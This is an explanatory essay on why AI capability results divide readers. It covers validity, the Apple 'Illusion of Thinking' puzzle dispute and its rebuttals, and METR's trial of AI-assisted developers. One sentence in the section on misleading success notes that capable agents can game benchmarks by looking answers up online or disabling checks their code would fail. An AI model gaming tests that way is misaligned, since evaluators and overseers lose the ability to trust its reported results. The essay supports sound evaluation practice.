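# Why AI capability results divide their readers, and how to design evaluations that hold up

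## What does a capability evaluation show, and what does it leave to interpretation?

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as solve mathematics problems, repair software or answer legal questions. Companies run such tests to compare models, governments to judge risks, and researchers to track progress. Each test produces answers, which are combined into a score. People then summarize the result in a single sentence, the headline claim, such as "AI reasons like an expert" or "AI cannot reason". This claim is often broader than anything the test measured. Readers who agree on the score can still disagree about the headline claim, because getting from one to the other takes several inferences, each open to challenge.

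### Basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and then produce text. They take in and produce text as tokens, which are often only part of a word. Many recent models write pages of intermediate working before they answer. Every token takes time and costs money, so a test normally has a token budget, a limit on the number of tokens a model may produce or use on a task.

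On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers surround it with software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. An agent in this sense acts, observes the effect and adjusts. Its score measures the model and scaffold together, so a new scaffold can raise or lower the score while the model stays the same.

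A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts (the instructions to the model), tools and budget to bring out the best a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (run by nine countries and the European Union), warns that weak elicitation can miss capabilities that a model has but does not display under default settings, and that prompts fitted too closely to particular questions can also distort the estimate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups settings, tools and token limits together as the "operational context" of a test. Two evaluators who give the same model the same questions are still running different tests if the operational context differs.

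### From raw output to headline

Four inferences connect what a model writes with what people conclude about it:

raw output → score → performance under the test's conditions → ability → headline claim

GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, separates what GSM8K is meant to measure ("multi-step mathematical reasoning") from the task (answering the word problems) and the metric (an exact match with a stored answer). Anyone can check whether an answer matches, but the claim that a match reflects reasoning needs separate support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning an idea that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for educational testing, that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. On that view, a benchmark that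 provides good evidence for a modest conclusion can still be poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

In an invented example, a researcher writes 100 puzzles about seating guests at a wedding. Each puzzle lists the guests, the tables and the pairs who must sit apart, with six guests in the easiest and forty in the hardest. A language model gets one attempt at each puzzle, with no tools and a limit of 4,000 tokens. A program compares each seating plan with a stored solution and marks 60 correct, and a newspaper reports that AI cannot plan.

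The first disagreement is about scoring. Many seating plans may satisfy a puzzle's rules, but the grading program stores only one as correct. A critic reads the 40 rejected plans, finds nine that break no rule, and puts the score at 69. The researcher replies that those nine ignored the instruction to list the tables in a set order. They disagree about whether following a format is part of planning. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats, which can be hard for a model in their own right.

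Suppose both sides agree that a model solved 60 of 100 puzzles in one run. Its performance is how well it would do on similar puzzles, under the same conditions, over many runs. Chance alone gives the score a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70, so a rival model's score of 66 would not establish that it is better. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Better methods are available. NIST, the US standards institute, has used statistical models of item difficulty to estimate how accurate 22 language models would be beyond the particular questions in three benchmarks.

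Chance is also the easier part of the problem. Classical test theory, the picture behind most reported averages, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption, and they add terms for systematic shifts. In simplified form:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

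Repeating the test reduces random error but doesn't correct a shift that every run shares. The choice of items can also greatly affect the result. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely. Testing only likely sentences would have made GPT-4 look much better at decoding.

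Readers then move from arguing about performance to arguing about ability. The seating failures cluster in the puzzles with more than 25 guests, and many of the transcripts stop mid-plan at the 4,000th token. Critics of Apple's 2025 puzzle study, "The Illusion of Thinking", raised a similar objection about token limits. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the model solves 88 puzzles. One reader concludes that it could plan all along. Another concludes that a system that needs so much text for a seating chart is trying arrangements one after another, and that this is not planning. They accept both scores but disagree about what counts as planning.

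Jo and Wilson call such a view of the ability a theory of capability, and they show that the choice of theory changes the result. A plain average counts every puzzle equally. Item response theory, common in school testing, estimates a hidden ability by taking into account how hard each puzzle is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates if they missed different puzzles. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that scoring 82% on a benchmark does not mean an agent has achieved 82% of the intended capability.

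The headline comes last, and it generalises from seating plans to planning, from one model to AI, and from "did not" to "cannot". A narrow description and a broad one can fit the same data. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a legal benchmark whose scored answers fit "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions from supplied text" equally well. The difference between the two descriptions shows only when a client needs the current law looked up and cited. Favourable headlines overgeneralise in the same way. Vendors advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on their design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

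Reynolds adds that an argument built from sound inferences may still be unsound, because the conclusion of one study need not be the starting point of the next. Suppose a laboratory shows that the model solves seating puzzles, and a hotel shows that its staff make fewer mistakes with an app built on that model. Both findings can be true without showing that the model can run a wedding. The hotel tested staff using an app on its own bookings, and its result might have been the same had the model done badly on the puzzles.

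### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, the behaviour observed on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet when experimenters show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that babies know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it.

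In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define a language model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that does not refer to knowledge. They collect cases in which the test caused the failure. Small models often do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, even though they assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. People seemed to outperform models on deeply nested sentences in a comparison that gave only the people instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models matched or outperformed the people. Allowing more tokens for intermediate working can also let the same model succeed where it had failed.

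A success is usually easier to interpret than a failure. It normally shows an ability, since a system that works out for itself how to seat forty quarrelsome guests must have the abilities the task requires. A failure may show a missing ability, but it may also result from a short budget, an unclear instruction or a faulty answer key.

One of the testing models that Jo and Wilson describe has two error rates. The slip rate *s* is how often a test-taker with the skill fails, and the guess rate *g* is how often one without it succeeds. A success is therefore (1 − *s*)/*g* times as likely from an able system as from an unable one, and a failure is (1 − *g*)/*s* times as likely from an unable system as from an able one. On a hard puzzle with a tight budget, *s* might be 0.5 and *g* 0.01. A success then favours ability by 50 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only about 2 to 1. If a looser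 budget lowers *s* to 0.05, the same failure counts against ability by about 20 to 1.

Failure can be strong evidence that a capability is missing, once an evaluator has removed other likely causes. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be unfit for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack human language than their failure to speak.

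Readers can disagree about whether a model's failure has a fair excuse. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that a language model matched or beat people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet. People coped but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's group answered that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did poorly without a tool for running code. This is a good reply if the gap between models and people closes once the models have such a tool; otherwise Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument.

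### When success misleads

The asymmetry depends on a low guess rate, and several things can raise it. The most common worry is contamination, where the training text included the test questions or close variants of them. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference, notes that even a model that wasn't trained on the exact question may be able to piece together an answer from similar ones, without the general skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

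Scoring loopholes distort results even more. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the scoring program counted an empty reply to these as correct. An agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Capable agents can also find loopholes themselves, by looking up the answers online or disabling checks that their code would fail.

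Hidden human help can also affect results. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans was reading the questioners' faces, and they did not know they were helping him. AI evaluators can also help a model without realizing it, by adjusting their prompts on the same questions whose results they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

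Results are harder to interpret when a model reaches the right answer by an unexpected method. Mitchell's group gave models and people puzzles about simple visual concepts and asked for the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. Mitchell infers that accuracy alone may overstate how well the models reason abstractly. Millière and Rathkopf caution against going further and treating every unhumanlike method as a fake, since a general method of addition is still addition even if no person would use it. The two positions are compatible. Evaluators can distinguish an ability from a trick by supplying new cases and checking whether the method carries over to them.

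### Task validity and construct validity

Task validity is whether each task can be solved as posed and is scored correctly. The seating puzzles lack it if one of them has no solution or if the program rejects good plans. Zhu and colleagues treat scoring separately, as "outcome validity", and set a stricter standard for the task, which is that an agent should be able to solve it if and only if the agent has the capability being tested. They found problems with the tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks, and problems with the scoring also in seven. Checking for such faults takes a lot of work, but whether they exist is mostly a matter of fact.

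Construct validity is whether success on the tasks reflects the ability named in the claim. A benchmark can lack it even when every task is flawless. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest taken without calculators, whose question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Agreement about construct validity is harder to reach, partly because the abilities lack settled definitions. About 78% of the benchmarks in the review came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only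 beginning to emerge".

### Partisan readers

"Partisan" here refers to a division over how much to expect of AI, not to political parties. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in an early 2025 call for research proposals that some experts expected AI agents to outperform professionals at almost every task before long, while others foresaw modest effects in limited areas. It also cited a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers whose median forecast gave even odds of automating all tasks by 2048 and all occupations by 2120, a 72-year gap between the answers to two questions that sound nearly alike.

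A result is favourable if it makes AI look more capable than many readers expected, and unfavourable if it makes AI look less capable than they expected. A reader who expects a great deal of AI sees a score of 60 out of 100 on the seating puzzles and asks about the token budget, while one who expects little sees 95 and asks whether the puzzles were in the training text. Partisan readers ask only the question that might give them a reason to dismiss an unwelcome score. Both questions are reasonable, and a careful evaluator would ask both about either result.

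## What happened after Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking"?

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The team gave the models puzzles of increasing size and found that they solved none beyond a certain size. Within a week, one prominent sceptic was asking whether the result was a knockout blow, and defenders of the technology were sharing a rebuttal that listed a language model as its first author. The rebuttal turned out to be a joke, although parts of it were right, and Apple later dropped some of the puzzles.

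### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Apple's researchers suspected that questions from the usual mathematics benchmarks had leaked into the models' training data. The models they tested scored lower on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants scored higher in 2025. The team therefore used puzzles, which researchers can make larger without changing the rules.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with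 a two-seat boat need 11 crossings. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps red and blue checkers along a line with one gap. In Blocks World, the solver moves lettered blocks into a new arrangement. The Blocks World prompt requested the shortest sequence of moves, but the grading program checked only whether the moves worked.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mostly compared reasoning models with closely related versions that answer without long reasoning. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and compared R1 with V3, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used OpenAI's o3-mini only where final answers were enough, because that model's reasoning is hidden from users. Each model produced 25 answers at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program replayed each answer move by move and failed it if any move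 was illegal.

On the smallest puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a "complete accuracy collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at around eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more working, but close to the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their token budget was unspent. The researchers also put the Hanoi algorithm into the prompt, so that a model had only to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, although following a method should take less computation than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as working them out.

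Longer solutions were not always harder to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, and could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and went wrong within the first few. Apple's team suspected that River Crossing solutions were rare on the web and that the models had memorised few of them.

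"The Illusion of Thinking" ends by suggesting that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but its limitations section describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". A reader could therefore take either a broad claim or a narrow one from the paper.

### The first reactions

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, took the broad reading of the study. He titled his first essay on it "A knockout blow for LLMs?" (large language models). In the *Communications of the ACM* version, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he wrote that he had no interest in an "AGI" that cannot do arithmetic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Marcus also made his case in the *Guardian*, again using the Tower of Hanoi as evidence.

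The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study had received far more attention than it deserved, and that its title had appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. He said he had only skimmed the study and had seen enough good rebuttals not to look further. He also said he did not care whether language models lead to AGI, only whether they are useful now. Marcus replied that a tool can be useful while predictions of imminent AGI are still wrong. They hardly disagreed on that point, since Willison was not asking whether language models lead to AGI.

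### A joke that readers took seriously

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), dated 10 June, was the rebuttal that spread furthest. It attributed the collapse to the design of the experiment. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, which wrote most of the text. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy.

Their comment makes three main objections. The models ran into their output limits on the Tower of Hanoi, and some wrote that they would stop listing moves because the pattern was clear. Mathematicians had already proved that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, instead of the list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

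The objection about River Crossing was correct and serious. Apple's main text gave the boat three seats for every puzzle above three pairs, too few to solve the larger ones, and a zero on an impossible puzzle doesn't measure reasoning. The comment also said that models had lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but it included no transcript of a model doing so.

The program test is weaker evidence than it appears. According to a footnote, there were too few trials for a statistically strong result. The comment says the test covered "the same models" as Apple's, but of the four it names, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's study. The larger problem is that writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so doing it shows that a model knows, or at least remembers, the method. Apple's researchers had given the models the method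 and reported that they could not reliably carry it out step by step, which can also be true of a model that writes the program correctly.

The objection about output limits was the weakest. Its arithmetic assumed that a model must write out the whole list again at every move, which made the limit appear to fall almost exactly where the models collapsed. Lawsen later corrected the arithmetic and conceded that the collapse comes before the limit. The comment also contained smaller errors. Its reference list gives the Apple study the preprint number of DeepSeek's R1 report. It also assigned two of the puzzles to classes of very hard computational problems without citing a source, and at least one of those classifications appears to be wrong.

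The comment still spread. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal" and repeated the claim that models had lost marks for spotting the impossible puzzles. Fudzilla (2025) credited the work to "a top boffin". The comment's title page gave Anthropic as the first author's employer, so readers could easily mistake it for the company's reply to Apple. *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as one of the authors and added that this might be the company's model.

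Lawsen then explained that he had meant the comment as a joke. According to The Decoder, he called going viral "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes him on why people were fooled. A researcher in the field had told Lawsen that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality, so what he thought was obvious satire looked like ordinary work. Kellogg posted this on 16 June, the same day Fudzilla presented the comment as a serious refutation.

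People who disliked Apple's conclusion kept sharing Lawsen's comment because it pointed out the impossible puzzles, while people who liked the conclusion could now dismiss all of it as a prank. Even if Lawsen was joking, that doesn't affect his point that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat.

### Does it count if the model writes a program?

Marcus seized on the revelation in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calling the comment an "error-ridden joke" and those still circulating it "pathetic". He also said that nobody had convincingly answered his earlier essay, in which he had responded to seven objections to the Apple study. One objection was that the findings were old news. He had agreed, and had asked why people then expected these models to lead to AGI. He thought the study fitted a pattern he had described since 1998, in which neural networks do well on material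 like their training data and badly on anything further away. He cited a new coding benchmark, designed to resist contamination, where the models of the time had scored zero on the hard problems.

A more careful criticism had appeared on 11 June, before the joke came to light. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, had rerun part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would respond that the list was too long to write by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list in the requested format without working it through. The newer Claude Opus 4 often did not attempt the list at all. Shojaee and colleagues had taken the falling effort as a sign of a limit on how far reasoning can scale. Chan's simpler explanation was that the models stopped using tokens on a method that was unlikely to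 work, which he called "evidence of good judgment". This could also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, since the models could already produce it.

Chan mainly argued against judging a model without the software people use with it. A language model that can run code solves the 15-disk tower in seconds, and ordinary chatbots already come with such tools. He added that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake himself and would write a script instead, so by the standard critics were applying to the models, he would lack general reasoning too.

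The blogger 0x4d44 reports in *One bad apple* that Claude, given Apple's own prompt and access to tools, wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, ran it and saved all the moves in a file. This is a single anecdote, and Apple's models had no way to do the same.

Marcus responded to the comparison with people by saying that he has always pictured AGI as combining the strengths of people with those of machines, and that a machine should not make mistakes in a long calculation. Chan readily agreed that these models are not AGI if AGI requires flawless lists of a thousand moves. But he wrote that the intelligence that matters includes noticing when a program would do the job better.

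By this point Marcus and Chan agreed on most of the facts, including that the models could not reliably write out long solutions by hand. Marcus's claim was about language models "on their own", and Chan's was about systems built from them. The remaining dispute is over construct validity. Someone who wants to know whether a model can follow a rule exactly for hundreds of steps will see a program as a way to avoid the test, while someone who wants to know whether a system can solve the puzzle will see the ban on programs as an artificial handicap.

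Chan acknowledged that his explanation doesn't cover everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get three pairs across in a two-seat boat, although this can be done in 11 crossings, an answer short enough for any model. Chan pointed out that River Crossing requires a search among many possible moves, while the Tower of Hanoi needs only a fixed routine. He also doubted that solutions with three pairs are rare on the web, because the puzzle is old and usually told about jealous husbands or about missionaries and cannibals. But he noticed that the models did much better when he used one of those familiar names, and that they sometimes gave the right answer even though their working had not reached it. He took this as a sign that they were recalling a stored solution, and called it the best case he could make for Apple's side.

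### What Apple changed

The revised version of the study leaves out the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. This removes the impossible puzzles and the towers whose solutions could not fit within the token budget. The revision also softens some of the language. For example, it changes the description of the rise and fall in effort from a "consistent pattern across all three reasoning models" to a "common pattern across most experiments".

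"The Illusion of Thinking" kept its conclusion but added new arguments for it. The models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, so the impossible puzzles weren't needed to show a collapse. In Tower of Hanoi, the models also tended to make their first mistake well before they ran out of room to write the solution, at around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

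This is a good reply to the claim that output limits cut the models off. It is a weaker reply to Chan. In Chan's transcripts, a model set the problem aside and then filled in the requested format anyway, and a list written that way would also contain an early mistake.

Early mistakes are also what ordinary unreliability would produce. Opus and Lawsen mention the relevant formula, in which the chance of a flawless answer is the accuracy of each step raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

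P(solved) = 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

which gives 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and under 1% for nine. The score collapses although the model is exactly as good at each move as it was before. Shojaee and colleagues consider it telling that models sometimes fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with ten. With a steady error rate of 1%, however, about 39% of attempts would go wrong before move 50 through chance alone, so a few such cases prove little. A sceptic can fairly answer that a system that was really following the rule would not slip once in every hundred moves.

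The revision shows that randomness in the model's output was not the main cause of its slips. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. With the temperature at zero, which removes the randomness, R1 did slightly worse. It collapsed at eight disks, where it had still solved 18.2% of the towers with the usual randomness.

Two other additions are less convincing. Apple's team repeated the supplied-algorithm test on Checker Jumping, and again the algorithm did not help. But this algorithm is a trial-and-error search with backtracking, which is much harder to carry out by hand than the Hanoi routine. The team also argues that River Crossing should have been the easier puzzle, because the search for an 11-move crossing is far smaller than the search for a 255-move Hanoi solution. But a solver who knows the Hanoi routine doesn't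 need to search at all, and the team later says in the revised paper that the difference may come from the models' training data.

### One move at a time

If the length of the answers caused the failures, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google. They described the current position, asked for the next few moves, and then started a new request from the resulting position. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and near that point it again wrote less reasoning per request.

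That result counts against the view that the Hanoi collapse was due only to the length of the answer. It also makes it less likely that Chan's reading fully explains the falling effort, since the model no longer had to produce a long list. However, each request was separate, so the model had to continue from a half-finished tower without its earlier plan. In a variant, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. They did worse, struggling with as few as four disks, and mostly moved disks back and forth legally without making progress.

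Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested Gemini on River Crossing, using only puzzles with a solution, and it solved them with up to 100 pairs. This doesn't completely reverse Apple's finding, because the large puzzles used a four-seat boat, which makes them easy. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back repeatedly, so no actor ever leaves their agent. A hundred pairs take 197 crossings this way. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat, which has a solution but leaves little room for error. Gemini did worst there and used the most tokens. It had little trouble with the two-seat boat, the version in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs. The researchers had to estimate Apple's success rates by eye from the published graphs, because Apple had not released the numbers.

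In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues, in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving one disk at a time through a software tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks themselves. But they failed on puzzles with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once.

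The transcripts suggest why. The models fell into loops, and when they returned to a position, they often repeated the moves that had failed. Su and colleagues also compared each model's choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the towers grew, the models' choices grew less like either player's, which fits a player with fixed habits better than one who is planning or exploring. The researchers suggest that writing a solution in one go may let a model recite a sequence it remembers from training, and that playing move by move removes this advantage.

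The study is small: each result comes from a single run, and no tower had more than eight disks. Only non-reasoning models used the tool, so the study did not test whether reasoning models would have escaped the loops. It also repeats the token formula that Lawsen had withdrawn. By that formula, an eight-disk solution would need more than 300,000 tokens, yet the researchers found that a limit of 30,000 never cut an answer short.

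Neither group let the models write a program, so neither tested Chan's argument about tools. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are evidence only about that generation.

### Where the claims stand

| Claim | What became of it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Models without code tools stop solving the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks | Survived for the models tested. Failures came at a similar or smaller size when models worked in short steps | Sceptics, including Marcus, as evidence that language models cannot reason reliably on their own |
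| Failure on River Crossing with six or more pairs shows a limit of reasoning | Withdrawn. Apple removed these puzzles, which had no solution | Critics of the study, as evidence of careless design |
| Models fail River Crossing even with three pairs | Survived for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat boat | Apple's team, in reply to the complaint about impossible puzzles |
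| Output limits explain the Hanoi collapse | Withdrawn by Lawsen as an explanation of where the collapse begins. It holds for the largest towers, which Apple removed | Some defenders of the models. Su and colleagues repeat the old formula, although their own results contradict it |
| Models can write a program that solves the 15-disk tower | Survived, though Lawsen ran few trials | Defenders, including Chan, as evidence that the models understand the puzzle |
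| Supplying the algorithm does not help | Survived in Apple's revision | Apple's team, as a failure to follow steps. Chan replies that the models already knew the algorithm |
| Models write less working as they near collapse | Survived as an observation, with its cause in dispute | Apple's team, as a limit on reasoning, and Chan, as a sensible choice |
| Language models face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning | Not established by puzzles of this kind | Sceptics, usually together with the Hanoi result |

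## How did one trial of AI-assisted programmers come to be cited by both sides?

In July 2025, a month after Apple's puzzle study, METR, which mostly tests what AI models can do on their own, published a trial of programmers working with AI. The programmers did real work on their own projects, so the objection to artificial puzzles did not apply. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Sceptics still cite the 19% as if it settled whether AI helps programmers, while enthusiasts dismiss the trial as a small study of old tools. METR later ran a second trial to update the result, and readers misread that one in both directions.

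### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and not allowed on 110. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available between February and June 2025. Developers reported their own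 working times. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was the best part of the design. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. METR measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In the trial, tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, that is about 23 extra minutes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 47.

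The developers had expected the opposite, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After finishing their tasks, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20%. They judged fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times.

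Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers relied on AI too much because they overrated it. They already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial was too small to establish how much each explanation mattered.

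The researchers expected people to overgeneralise, so they published a list of conclusions that the trial does not support:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers.
- AI does not speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will not speed up developers in this same setting in the near future.
- There is no better way to use the existing tools in this setting.
- Developers with much more experience of AI would not be faster with it.
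- AI did not speed up these developers on any of their tasks.

METR (2025) later described struggling to title its main chart, which it expected people to share without the rest of the paper. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" had stronger evidence, since even the low end of the interval was far from what the developers believed. It also seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But many METR researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and they worried about playing down the slowdown because it did not fit their views. So they started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much detail about the setting as would fit.

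### Two ways to cite 19%

The day after publication, the machine-learning researcher Recht (2025) summed up the Twitter reaction as "Bro, that's clearly wrong" and the Bluesky reaction as "See, I told you so."

Some news reports limited the finding to the kind of developers studied. Reuters, in a story listed in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), wrote that AI slows down "some experienced" developers. The Register's headline left out that limit, and the blog post *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster* reused the headline as its title. The blogger wanted the paper to appear in the news feeds of AI companies' chief executives.

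In September 2025, The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* opened with the trial as evidence about the whole economy, arguing that the promised productivity gains seemed very far from materialising. It treated a failure in coding as especially telling because that is where people claim the most for AI. But METR tested programmers who had spent five years on their projects, and they have less to gain from an assistant than people new to the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives better support for the worry about the wider economy. It studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains only partly reached the firms' output. With AI agents, people had to spend longer reviewing the code.

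AI tools had changed a great deal by March 2026, but Kovac (2026) still used the trial's original figure. The article gave the trial's date and setting, then answered in the present tense whether AI assistants make experienced developers faster: "They don't." It also called the result "Not statistically ambiguous". The interval does exclude zero, but it includes a slowdown of only 2%, which would be too small to be of much interest.

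Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding cuts developer efficiency by 19%") reported the result as news in July 2026. The article described the 16 developers and their projects, but it presented the findings as limits of current tools without saying when the trial took place. The headline also turned a 19% increase in completion time into a 19% drop in efficiency, although someone who takes 19% longer gets about 16% less done in an hour.

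People who expected more of AI usually objected that 16 developers were too few and that the tools were out of date. Sixteen people are too few to represent programmers in general, as METR acknowledges. The small number is a weaker objection to the comparison between working with and without AI, because METR randomly assigned 246 tasks to one condition or the other.

The complaint that the trial used old tools became correct only with time. In July 2025, Goedecke's *METR's AI productivity study is really good* praised the trial for using the latest models when many other studies relied on older ones. One of the 16 developers accepted that AI might have slowed people down in early 2025, but thought the models had improved so much since February that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

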